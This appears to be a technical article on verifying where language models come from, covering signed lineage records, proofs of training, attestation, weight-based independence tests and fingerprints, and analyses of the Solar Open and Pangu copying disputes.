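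A user could instead repeat the quantization and compare hashes, but the same recipe does not always give the same file. Liu and Tsai found that one cause is how different processors calculate $a \times b + c$. Some round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others round only at the end. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits, and let $a = 1.3$, $b = 1.8$ and $c = 0.02$. With two roundings, the product 2.34 becomes 2.3, and adding 0.02 gives 2.32, which also rounds to 2.3. With one rounding, the total is 2.36, which rounds to 2.4. Differences like this occasionally make the quantizing program choose a different scale for a block of weights and therefore store different numbers.

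The resulting models are practically equivalent. When Liu and Tsai quantized one model both ways, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 one way and 10.744 the other. An allowlist containing only one of the two hashes would needlessly reject the other file.

Liu and Tsai also examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Of the 198 that contained weights in that format, none included enough information about the software and settings for an outsider to reproduce the files. For 148 of them, the original weights and any calibration data were available, so only the record of how the program ran was missing. The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four collections and succeeded with one using only the published details. After they supplied the rounding setting and the precision used for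 each part of the model, seven matched exactly on ordinary PC processors.

This is encouraging because publishers could record both details with almost no effort. Even then, an exact match would show only that the publisher quantized the stated weights honestly. The quantized copy would still reproduce any hidden fault in those weights.

### Signed records of descent

Fine-tuning needs a similar record, linking the parent's hash to the child's. Harbour could publish a statement $s$ with four parts and sign it:

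$$s = \big(h(\text{Alder}),\; h(\text{training data}),\; \text{training procedure},\; h(\text{Clerk})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the hash of the files. A buyer would hash Clerk, find the result in the statement, check Harbour's signature and read Alder's hash. The buyer could then look for a statement with Alder as the child, and continue back to a model that someone trained from scratch. CoSAI calls this signature chaining and treats it as a more advanced stage than signing files. The chain solves the allowlist's problem, because an organisation can approve Alder and every model with an unbroken chain back to it.

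A bill of materials puts similar information into an inventory. The idea comes from ordinary software, where the inventory lists a product's components so that users can check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can record a model's ancestors and descendants. If someone discovered a fault in Alder, a company with complete inventories could search them for every product that contains Alder or a declared derivative.

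In May 2026, the G7 cybersecurity agencies (2026) published their first guidance on what such an inventory should contain for AI. SecurityWeek lists seven groups of information, including those on models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. TechInformed notes that the guidance is voluntary.

These records depend on each developer telling the truth. CoSAI acknowledges that users must decide whose claims to trust, and that they will trust a developer less after catching it in a lie. Harbour could sign a false statement that it trained Clerk from scratch, and the signature would still be valid. The signature would prove that Harbour made the claim, which might help in a later lawsuit, but the buyer might never learn that the claim was false. Most uploaders to Hugging Face don't name a parent model. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) observe that developers rarely bind claims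 about training to the model files cryptographically.

An independent build service could train the model and sign the record itself, giving Harbour fewer opportunities to lie. The buyer would then have to trust the service and whoever can give it instructions. The attack on Ultralytics shows how that trust can be misplaced.

### Proving that the training happened

Proofs of training aim to replace the developer's word with evidence that others can check. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers save checkpoints during training and record which data they used at each step. A verifier picks a few stretches of the run, starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each and repeats the training. If $\theta_{t+k}$ is the developer's saved checkpoint after $k$ steps and $\theta'_{t+k}$ is the verifier's result, the stretch passes when

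$$\lVert \theta'_{t+k} - \theta_{t+k} \rVert \le \delta$$

The allowance $\delta$ is necessary because two honest runs on graphics processors drift apart through rounding.

Storing a hundred checkpoints of an 8-billion-weight model takes 1.6 terabytes, before counting the extra data needed to resume training from each. The verifier also needs the training data, which may be confidential, and enough computing power to repeat part of the run. Checking only a few stretches of the run takes less computing power but can miss a false one. If 20 of 100 stretches are false, a verifier who checks five at random has a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one is false, the chance is 5%.

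The more serious weakness is that a forger can exploit $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that someone who had not done the training could forge records that passed the test, with less computation than real training. Fine-tuning is easier to verify than training from scratch, because a verifier might be able to repeat the whole run, which took one day in Harbour's case.

Zero-knowledge proofs can show cryptographically that a calculation was done correctly, without anyone repeating it or revealing the data. They require an enormous amount of extra computing. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving 8,000 steps would take 83 days, and even a small language model has more than 100 times as many weights.

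A weaker proof may be enough. Shang (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted base only within preset limits. A buyer could then confirm the relationship between Clerk and Alder without relying on Harbour's account of the training. But limiting the size of the change would not guarantee that Clerk behaves like Alder, because preference training can substantially change a model's answers while changing its weights by less than 0.1%.

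### When there is no file to hash

A customer who uses Clerk through a website never receives its files, so Harbour could publish a signed manifest and then run something else. One way to check is attestation, which relies on secure hardware. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The hardware hashes the software it loads there, and that software can hash the weights. The processor then signs a report of these hashes with a key that traces back to the processor's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the reported hashes with the published ones.

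The report is useful only if it is also tied to the customer's own answer, since Harbour could otherwise attest one machine and send questions to another. A draft at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, defines a signed receipt for a single answer and covers two kinds of secure hardware, from Amazon and Intel. Companies including AMD, Intel and Microsoft back TRACE, a broader standard for evidence about running AI systems, which the Linux Foundation took over in August 2026 (Kovacs, 2026, *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*). These tools are still new, and the public demonstration of a related standard, which restricts weights to approved hardware, used made-up evidence rather than evidence from real chips (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

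Secure hardware slows models down only slightly. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 10% for typical questions to language models. The bigger concern is physical access. In 2025, the *TEE.fail* attack extracted the keys that Intel servers use to sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker forge those reports. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator of a hosted model has, and the operator is the party the customer is trying to check.

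A zero-knowledge proof of inference does not depend on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, and then proves that an answer came from those weights without revealing them. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports such a proof for a model with 13 billion weights. Producing it took just under 15 minutes, for a calculation that normally takes seconds at most. That may be acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for every message in a conversation.

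With either method, the customer still needs something to compare the result with. If a provider keeps its weights secret, a published hash or commitment can show customers that today's model is the one an auditor examined last month, but not which model it descends from. Most hosted services offer neither kind of proof, so customers have to rely on the provider's word or on statistical tests of the model's answers.

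## Testing from the weights whether two models share an origin

The obvious way to test whether two models share an origin is to compare corresponding entries in their weights. The cosine similarity between an instruction-tuned model's weights and its base model's is usually close to 1, while for separately trained models it is typically below 0.2. This comparison catches most derivatives, but it fails if someone has rearranged the weights. It also doesn't show how likely a given similarity is to arise by chance.

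### Why a copy can look unrelated

Much of a language model consists of feed-forward blocks. In a simple two-layer block, the matrix $W_1$ turns the incoming numbers $x$ into a list of intermediate values, called hidden units. A function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately, and a second matrix, $W_2$, combines the results:

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

Each row of $W_1$ produces one hidden unit, and the corresponding column of $W_2$ uses it. The order of the units is arbitrary. If $P$ is a matrix that rearranges them, then applying it to the rows of $W_1$ and the columns of $W_2$ leaves the output unchanged:

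$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ treats every unit alike, and the second because $P^{\top}$ undoes $P$.

Suppose that $W_1$ has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), that $W_2$ is (1, 5), and that $\sigma$ leaves positive numbers unchanged. The input (1, 1) gives hidden units of 2 and 3 and an output of 2 + 15 = 17. Swapping the two hidden units changes the rows of $W_1$ to (0, 3) and (2, 0) and changes $W_2$ to (5, 1), and the output is 15 + 2 = 17. The two versions give the same output for every input, but the cosine similarity between their $W_1$ matrices is 0.

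Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 feed-forward blocks. The number of possible orders of one block's units has nearly 40,000 digits, so an examiner cannot try them all. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the hidden units of fine-tuned models from four families, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. This removed nearly all of the cosine similarity to the base model, which fell by 0.93 to 0.99.

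Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder anything, so reordering matters mainly when someone wants to hide a model's origin. The same symmetry also lets examiners calculate what chance alone would produce.

### An exact test

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for rejecting a null hypothesis, the assumption that two models began training from independent random weights. Two models that started from separate random weights count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one was distilled from the other.

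To test Clerk against Alder, an examiner would do the following:

1. Choose a measure of similarity, such as how close the corresponding weights are, and calculate it for Alder and Clerk.
2. Make a copy of Alder with its hidden units in a random order. The copy gives the same answers as Alder.
3. Calculate the similarity between this copy and Clerk.
4. Repeat the second and third steps $T$ times and count the copies that are at least as similar to Clerk as the real Alder is.

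If the original similarity is $s$ and the similarities for the shuffled copies are $s_1, \dots, s_T$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{t : s_t \ge s\}}{T+1}$$

With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, or 0.001, which occurs when the real Alder is more similar to Clerk than every shuffled copy is. If 499 copies are at least as similar to Clerk as the real Alder is, the p-value is 0.5, and the test provides no evidence of a relationship.

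The calculation works because Alder's training was as likely to produce a shuffled Alder as the real one. Developers draw the starting weights at random, with every order of hidden units equally likely, and the usual training methods update each unit without regard to its position. The real order is therefore no more likely than a random one to fit Clerk well if Clerk is unrelated to Alder. If Clerk inherited Alder's weights, it also inherited their order, so the real Alder fits it better than the shuffled versions do.

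The p-value is exact whatever data the models learned from. The assumptions about training apply only to the model that the examiner shuffles, so Alder's owner doesn't have to trust anything Harbour says about Clerk. An unusual training method that set hidden units' learning rates by their position would break those assumptions.

The guarantee protects against falsely identifying unrelated models as copies, but the test can still miss real copies, so a high p-value doesn't prove that two models are independent. If Harbour had shuffled Clerk's hidden units after training, the real Alder would fit Clerk no better than the shuffled versions of Alder, and the p-value would probably be unremarkable.

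A p-value of 0.001 is also less impressive in a large search. An owner who tests 950 unrelated models and flags every p-value of 0.001 or below should expect about one false positive. Getting much smaller p-values by shuffling would take a huge number of comparisons between models with billions of weights, so Zhu and colleagues devised a shortcut. A program pairs each hidden unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, using each unit once. In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In unrelated models, the pairing should be a random order. If $d_i$ is the difference in position between the two units in pair $i$, and there are $h$ units, the rank correlation is

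$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 when every unit pairs with its counterpart and about 0 when the order is random. Its distribution under random ordering is known, so computing a p-value requires no shuffling. With 11,008 units, even a correlation of 0.1 has a p-value below $10^{-25}$.

The examiner can then combine the results from different layers using Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values. For example, two layers with p-values of 0.05 each give a combined p-value of 0.017. In a model with 32 layers, a slight resemblance in each layer can add up to very strong evidence of a shared origin.

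### What the exact test found

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to all 210 pairs of 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The test identified all 69 pairs that had a common origin. The shuffling version gave a p-value of 0.01, the smallest possible with 99 shuffles. The faster versions gave p-values below $10^{-307}$, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent.

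The 69 pairs included some heavily retrained models. Llemma, a maths model, descends from Llama 2 7B through further training on 750 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. By contrast, the p-value for Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 70B was 0.57, even though Meta made both.

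Comparing the models' predictions was much less reliable. Meta built the programming model CodeLlama from Llama 2, but CodeLlama's predictions were further from Llama 2's than those of the original Llama and Amber, neither of which shares weights with Llama 2. Heavy training on code had changed CodeLlama's behaviour far more than it had obscured the origin of its weights.

To check for false positives, the researchers trained two models with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. They compared the models at four points in training, up to 18 billion tokens. The p-values from the exact tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, so similar training alone did not make the models look related. Commercial models train for far longer, but the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of training.

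The test cannot distinguish a parent and child from two siblings, so working out which model came first requires other evidence.

### When the copy has a different shape

A developer can remove layers, narrow them or shuffle the hidden units, and the exact test then either doesn't apply or may miss the connection. Zhu and colleagues have a second test for these cases, which takes advantage of a feature of modern feed-forward blocks. Most language models use three matrices in each block rather than two:

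$$y = D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the block multiplies each entry of $Gx$ by the entry in the same position of $Ux$. Anyone who reorders the rows of $G$ therefore has to reorder the rows of $U$ in the same way to keep the same products.

The test pairs the hidden units of the two models twice, once by comparing the values from $G$ and once by comparing those from $U$. Suppose a copier has moved Alder's units 1, 2 and 3 to positions 3, 1 and 2. Both pairings will recover the order 3, 1, 2, and their agreement reveals the copy. With unrelated models, the two pairings should usually disagree.

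The drawback is that the result is no longer an exact p-value, because there is no proof that the pairings for unrelated models are independent. In practice, though, the results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. For every related pair, the result was below $10^{-307}$.

The researchers also tried to defeat the test. They took Vicuna, a fine-tune of Llama 2, and replaced each of its 32 feed-forward blocks, one at a time, with a block twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the original. The test still detected the relationship in every case, even though none of the new block's weights came from Llama 2. This suggests that imitating a block closely enough also recreates much of its internal structure.

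The test works block by block, so it can show which part of a model someone reused. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and the test identified which of the larger model's 32 layers probably became the smaller one's 28. It also showed that the surviving hidden units came from throughout each original block, not just the beginning. StripedHyena-Nous-7B has a partly different architecture from Mistral 7B, but the exact test's weight comparison found that the two probably share some attention matrices and the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers.

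### Fingerprints that ignore the order

Other researchers avoid the matching step by measuring properties that reordering doesn't change. These measurements are quick to compare and often small enough to store for thousands of models, but most lack a guaranteed false positive rate, so someone has to choose a threshold.

SELF, a method from Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, uses the weights that control attention, the part of a model that determines which earlier words affect the current one. It multiplies two attention matrices together, $X = W_QW_K^{\top}$, and calculates the singular values of the product, which describe how much a matrix stretches space in different directions. A copier could reorder the rows with $P$ and also apply an invertible matrix $C$ to one attention matrix and its inverse to the other. The product then becomes

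$$(PW_QC)(PW_KC^{-\top})^{\top} = PW_QCC^{-1}W_K^{\top}P^{\top} = PXP^{\top}$$

$C$ cancels out, and reordering the rows and columns of a matrix doesn't affect its singular values. SELF combines these values with a similar set of eigenvalues to make a fingerprint of 4,096 numbers, then adds up the differences between two models' fingerprints.

In the main test, descendants of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 2 7B were at distances of up to 21, and the nearest unrelated model was at 34.5. After seeing those results, the researchers set the threshold at 24. A version of Llama 2 pruned to 1.3 billion weights was at 23.25, just below the threshold. The threshold therefore fits the models in the experiment, but it might have missed a slightly more heavily pruned model.

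Thakur and Khoury multiply the two matrices of a feed-forward block instead, $M = W_2W_1$, and reordering the hidden units again cancels out. But the products also have something in common in unrelated models. Training tends to give them large, similar numbers along the diagonal, so the researchers subtract the average of the diagonal entries before comparing them:

$$R = M - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}I$$

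Here $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries, $d$ is the number of rows and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A small example shows how much difference this makes:

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine between these matrices is 18/19, or about 0.95, entirely because of the threes. After the subtraction, each matrix has a single 1, in a different place, so the cosine is zero.

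The resulting score, called a centred residual signature, was above 0.99 for Llama 2 7B and two light fine-tunes of it. It was 0.336 for CodeLlama and at most 0.0004 for seven unrelated models of the same shape. Student models distilled into fresh weights also scored close to zero in a smaller experiment. The gap is large, but a p-value based on seven unrelated models can't be lower than 1/8, because an eighth unrelated model would have a one-in-eight chance of scoring highest. The method also works only on models with the same depth and width.

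Two other methods run the models and observe what happens inside. AttnDiff, which Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *ATTNDIFF*, uses pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". It records how the change of word redirects attention in each part of the model. TrFP, from Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, follows the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as each layer updates it. If $h_l$ is the state before layer $l$ and $h_{l+1}$ is the state after it, TrFP measures the relative size of the update,

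$$\rho_l = \frac{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}{\lVert h_l\rVert}$$

along with how much $\rho_l$ has changed since the previous layer and how far the state has moved from its starting point. These are all based on lengths, and the length of a list of numbers doesn't depend on their order.

The different teams often tested the same descendants of Llama 2 7B:

| Method | What it compares | CodeLlama 7B | Llama 2 pruned to 1.3B | Unrelated models |
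|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence tests | Pairing of hidden units | p below $10^{-307}$ | Matching layers found | p spread between 0 and 1 |
| SELF | Distance between attention fingerprints | 12.7 | 23.3 | 34.5 or more |
| Centred residual signatures | Similarity of feed-forward products | 0.336 | Cannot compare | 0.0004 or less |
| AttnDiff | Similarity of changes in attention | 0.989 | 0.988 | Disputed |
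| TrFP | Similarity of layer-by-layer updates | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.248 on average |

Some papers count "distilled" models, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as descendants. SELF places this model very close to its Qwen base, but that result reflects the weights inherited from Qwen, not the distillation from R1.

### Similar thinking without shared weights

AttnDiff's results on unrelated models vary greatly between studies. Zhang and colleagues report similarities below 0.22 for unrelated families in one experiment. In their larger test of 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 identified every related model, but precision was only 82%, which implies eight false positives, about a quarter of the unrelated models. Tang and colleagues, using their own prompts and a threshold of 0.5, found that AttnDiff wrongly classified 71.4% of 672 unrelated pairs as related. REEF, an earlier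 method that compares models' internal states at a single layer, misclassified all of them.

Part of the problem is CKA, the similarity measure that both methods use. It measures how closely two models agree on which prompts are similar to each other. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each representing 200 prompts with 8,192 numbers per prompt, and got a CKA of 0.976. A standard correction reduced it to 0.001. But even after the correction, the internal states of seven unrelated models had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for untrained networks with the same designs. Models that learn from similar text apparently come to represent it in similar ways, so a method that compares those representations can wrongly indicate a shared origin.

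TrFP correctly classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs in the same experiment. But its developers ran the comparison, and the fixed threshold of 0.5 suits TrFP better than the other methods. AttnDiff gave related pairs an average score of 0.988 and unrelated pairs 0.751, so a higher threshold would have separated them better. In AttnDiff's own test, a threshold of 0.9 produced no false positives but missed about a fifth of the related models.

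Comparisons with older methods are not very consistent either. The papers on TrFP, SELF and AttnDiff report similarities of 0.02, 0.26 and 0.51 respectively for the same older fingerprint on the same pair of models, Llama 2 and CodeLlama. Much of this spread must come from differences in how each team applied the fingerprint, so a ranking from any one paper is weak evidence. An examiner needs to test a method on models known to be related and on models known to be unrelated before relying on it in a dispute.

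### Copiers who know the test

Several of these methods were also tested against an attacker who knows how the fingerprint works and trains the model to change it. Tang and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't know which 200 prompts the owner will use, and so has to train on others. The similarity fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, on the attacker's prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's. More aggressive attempts damaged the model without reducing the similarity on the owner's prompts much further.

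This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only two models and 1,000 training steps. It also shows that TrFP offers little protection once the prompts leak. AttnDiff had a similar result in a test on one pair of models. When the copier knew 12 of the 60 prompt pairs, the similarity on those 12 fell from 0.992 to 0.738, but on a fresh set of prompts it was still 0.991.

If a test's prompts are secret, the accused developer can't check it, and an accuser could choose prompts that make unrelated models look alike. A neutral examiner could choose new prompts for each case. Methods that use only the weights avoid this problem, but a copier then knows exactly what the examiner will measure. SELF held up well in one experiment, where training designed to change the fingerprint left it within a distance of 17 of the original, even after the model had become much worse at predicting text. Centred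 residual signatures were less secure in a small test network, where the copier lowered the score to the threshold with a 1.5% loss of performance and reliably below it with a 12% loss.

### A ready-made tool

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, a free program, combines several of these ideas. Help Net Security describes five measurements. Two use the embeddings, one comparing their geometric relationships and the other their sizes. The third uses the normalization weights, which rescale numbers between layers. The fourth compares how the overall size of the weights varies with depth, and the fifth compares corresponding weights directly. The kit ignores the tokenizer when calculating the score, because unrelated models such as StableLM and Pythia can use the same one. It can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models to look for possible ancestors.

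Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.963:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision was 98.1% and recall was 94.6%. With four errors in total, these figures imply that the kit missed three related pairs and wrongly matched one unrelated pair. It detected every ordinary fine-tune and quantized copy, and correctly classified OpenLLaMA, an independent reproduction of Llama, as unrelated to Llama 2.

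All four errors involved extreme changes to a model's structure. In one, a developer had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer model half as wide. In another, a developer had rebuilt the vocabulary before further training. Cisco considers these fundamental limits of comparing weights. The distillation case counts as an error partly because Cisco defines a distilled model as related to its teacher even if it inherits no weights.

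Precision would be lower in a large search, where descendants would make up a much smaller share of the models than in the benchmark's almost even mix. In the earlier example of 1,000 models with 50 descendants, the kit would find about 47 descendants and wrongly flag about 17 other models, a precision of 74%. This estimate is very uncertain because it relies on a single false match in the benchmark.

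The kit first compares the models' technical specifications, before looking at the weights. According to Help Net Security, it classifies pairs with identical specifications as related. If it makes no further checks, it would wrongly match two models that different teams trained from scratch using the same published design.

### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026, a Korean company publicly alleged that Solar Open 100B, a model released by another Korean company, Upstage, was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model from Zhipu AI. Upstage had said it trained Solar from scratch, as a government programme required. The main evidence for the allegation was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalization weights.

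That would be extraordinary for most weights, but not for normalization weights. Developers usually set them all to 1 at the start of training, rather than to random values, and the weights tend to stay positive. Any two lists of positive numbers point in roughly the same direction, even if they are unrelated.

Suppose that both lists have $n$ entries, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and that there is no connection between them. Multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results gives about $nm^2$. The squared length of each list is $n(m^2+s^2)$. The cosine is therefore

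$$\cos \approx \frac{nm^2}{n(m^2+s^2)} = \frac{m^2}{m^2+s^2}$$

If the standard deviation is 18.2% of the mean, the cosine is $1/(1+0.182^2)$, or 96.8%. So unrelated models can produce the same figure that seemed to prove copying.

The lists (0.82, 0.82, 1.18, 1.18) and (0.82, 1.18, 0.82, 1.18) have a cosine of 96.9%, even though knowing whether an entry in the first is high or low doesn't help predict the same entry in the second. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every entry leaves lists of 0.18s and −0.18s, whose cosine is zero. The cosine after this subtraction is the correlation coefficient. Two unrelated lists of 4,096 numbers would nearly always have a correlation within 0.05 of zero, while a lightly fine-tuned copy should have a correlation close to 1 with the original.

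A shuffling test would also have revealed the problem. Shuffling one model's normalization weights doesn't change their mean or standard deviation, so the cosine similarity between unrelated models would stay at about 96.8%. If one model were a real copy of the other, the similarity would fall because shuffling would break the match between corresponding entries.

*Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a follow-up from Sionic AI, the company that made the accusation, reports the original cosine similarity as 0.99. Two unrelated lists of numbers would also reach 0.99 if each had a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. The company now accepts that the shared mean can inflate cosine similarity, and that the figure means little unless compared with those for other pairs of models.

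Upstage had meanwhile shown its training logs and intermediate checkpoints at a public session, and Sionic AI's chief executive had apologised. Training logs are useful evidence because a model with random weights begins by guessing almost at random. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, its average error at the start, measured as a natural logarithm, is $\ln 200{,}000 \approx 12.2$. A model that started with GLM's weights would normally begin much lower. A dishonest company could fake a log, but a consistent series of checkpoints, which outsiders could test against GLM, would be harder to fake.

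### The Pangu and Qwen allegation

The evidence was stronger in an earlier dispute over Huawei's model Pangu Pro MoE. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, which has several feed-forward blocks in each layer and uses only some of them at a time. A developer can "upcycle" an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model by copying its feed-forward blocks and training further.

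Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each of the four attention matrices in every layer, then tracked how it changed from layer to layer. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they examined had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. They found similar patterns in the feed-forward blocks and in an openly documented case of Alibaba upcycling one of its own models.

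Correlation removes the shared mean that misled the Solar analysis, and the comparison with other pairs provides a baseline, though a weak one. Correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between mostly unrelated models show that the measure picks up common features of how language models change from layer to layer. Two quantities that both increase with depth can correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 2, 4, 8 have a correlation of 0.96. Twelve models also make only 66 pairs, some of them related, which is too few to show how often an unrelated pair would reach 0.927.

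The method also discards almost all the information in the weights. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers and 14 billion weights, but its attention fingerprint is only 192 numbers. Matrices with similar standard deviations can contain completely different weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, denied the allegation in July 2025, saying it had not made the model by further training another company's model. It acknowledged using some open-source code and said it had followed the licences. Shared code would not explain the correlations, nor is it evidence that weights were copied.

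The correlations justify further investigation but don't establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models' weights are public, so an examiner could compare the attention matrices entry by entry, allowing for reordering, and test the result against shuffled copies. If thousands of individual rows matched, coincidence would be far less plausible than it is for four similar curves.

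## Working out which model came first

Even if thousands of rows in Pangu's attention matrices matched rows in Qwen's, the match alone would not show which company had copied the other. Distances and cosine similarities are symmetric, so swapping the two models gives the same number. To work out which model came first, an examiner needs further evidence from the weights or from records of how the developers made the models.

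### Distance and heavy tails

Suppose an examiner has three related models, X, Y and Z. The weights of X and Y are a distance of 1 apart, as are those of Y and Z, but those of X and Z are 1.4 apart. Y is evidently between the other two, but three histories are still possible: X led to Y and then Z, Z led to Y and then X, or Y is the parent of both X and Z.

A method called MoTHer, from Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, chooses between such histories using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains:

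$$k = \frac{E\left[(w-\mu)^4\right]}{\left(E\left[(w-\mu)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $\mu$ is the average weight in its layer, and $E$ means the average over the layer. The lists (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and (−2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2) have the same mean and variance, but the first has a kurtosis of 1 and the second a kurtosis of 4.

In the image-recognition models the researchers studied, the kurtosis of the weights rose almost steadily during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a model needs more varied weights for broad data than for one narrow task. In a family of fine-tuned models, the one with the highest kurtosis is therefore probably the ancestor. If the ancestor is Y, then X and Z are its children.

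For larger collections, a program scores every possible parent-child link by the distance between the two models, plus a penalty if their kurtosis indicates that the proposed child came first. It then finds the tree with the lowest total score in which every model except the root has one parent. For LoRA models, MoTHer replaces the distance with the rank of the difference between the two models' weights. With rank-16 adapters, this rank is at most 16 between a child and its parent but can reach 32 between two siblings.

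The researchers tested MoTHer mainly on image models they had fine-tuned themselves, so they knew the true trees. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 94% for full fine-tuning and 96% to 100% for LoRA, but it fell to 79% on a tree of 121 models spanning five generations. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got three of the four links right. It labeled version 1.4 a child of version 1.3, but the two are siblings.

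For Stable Diffusion, the researchers had to reverse the kurtosis rule because each new version came from further broad training. This is a serious limitation, since an examiner must already know which kind of training took place to choose the right rule. It is hard to say which rule would suit Llemma, a maths model that had 750 billion tokens of further training, and the wrong choice would put the models in the wrong order.

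MoTHer does much worse on language models. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 16 families, and it found the right root in only three. Kurtosis gave the right direction for 79% of supervised fine-tunes but only 53% of models trained by reinforcement learning or preference methods, hardly better than chance. Those methods often move the weights by less than 0.1%, which probably leaves too little change in kurtosis to measure. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but the gap is wide.

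### A third model as a witness

The method starts at each of the two models in turn and compares the direction to the other model with the direction to a third member of the family, called the witness. For example, a base model B might have two children, C and D, whose training changed the weights by equal amounts in unrelated directions. If each model had only two weights, B could be at (0, 0), C at (1, 0) and D at (0, 1).

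Seen from B, the changes that lead to C and D are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. Seen from C, the change back to B is (−1, 0) and the change to D is (−1, 1). Their cosine is

$$\frac{(-1)(-1) + 0 \times 1}{1 \times \sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

Both routes out of C involve undoing C's own training, so they share a direction that the routes out of B do not. An examiner who doesn't know whether B or C came first can calculate both cosines, using D as the witness, and pick the model with the lower cosine as the parent.

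Real models have many weight matrices, and the test calculates a cosine for each. For matrix $\ell$, seen from B, the statistic is

$$\text{overlap}_\ell(B;C,D) = \frac{\langle C_\ell - B_\ell,\; D_\ell - B_\ell\rangle}{\lVert C_\ell - B_\ell\rVert\,\lVert D_\ell - B_\ell\rVert}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying corresponding entries and adding up the results. The test then averages over the matrices, leaving out the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights. A variant compares only the 16 strongest directions in each change.

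Li and colleagues tested 16 base language models and 160 descendants. The average overlap was 0.02 measured from the parent and 0.55 measured from the child, not far from the idealised values of 0 and 0.71. With one witness, the test gave the right direction in 95.3% of 1,542 decisions. Averaging over every available witness raised this to 99.4% and identified the root of each of the 16 families.

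The errors are easier to understand with a little more algebra. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between the two children's changes, seen from the parent, and let $\lambda$ be the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's. The test gives the right answer when

$$\rho < \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1. The answer can be wrong when two siblings had nearly the same training, which makes $\rho$ large, or when the child barely moved, which makes $\lambda$ small. One child of the small model SmolLM2-135M had moved only about 1/51,000 as far as its witness. This lowered the limit on $\rho$ to 0.00001, and the actual value of 0.0003 exceeded it and reversed the answer.

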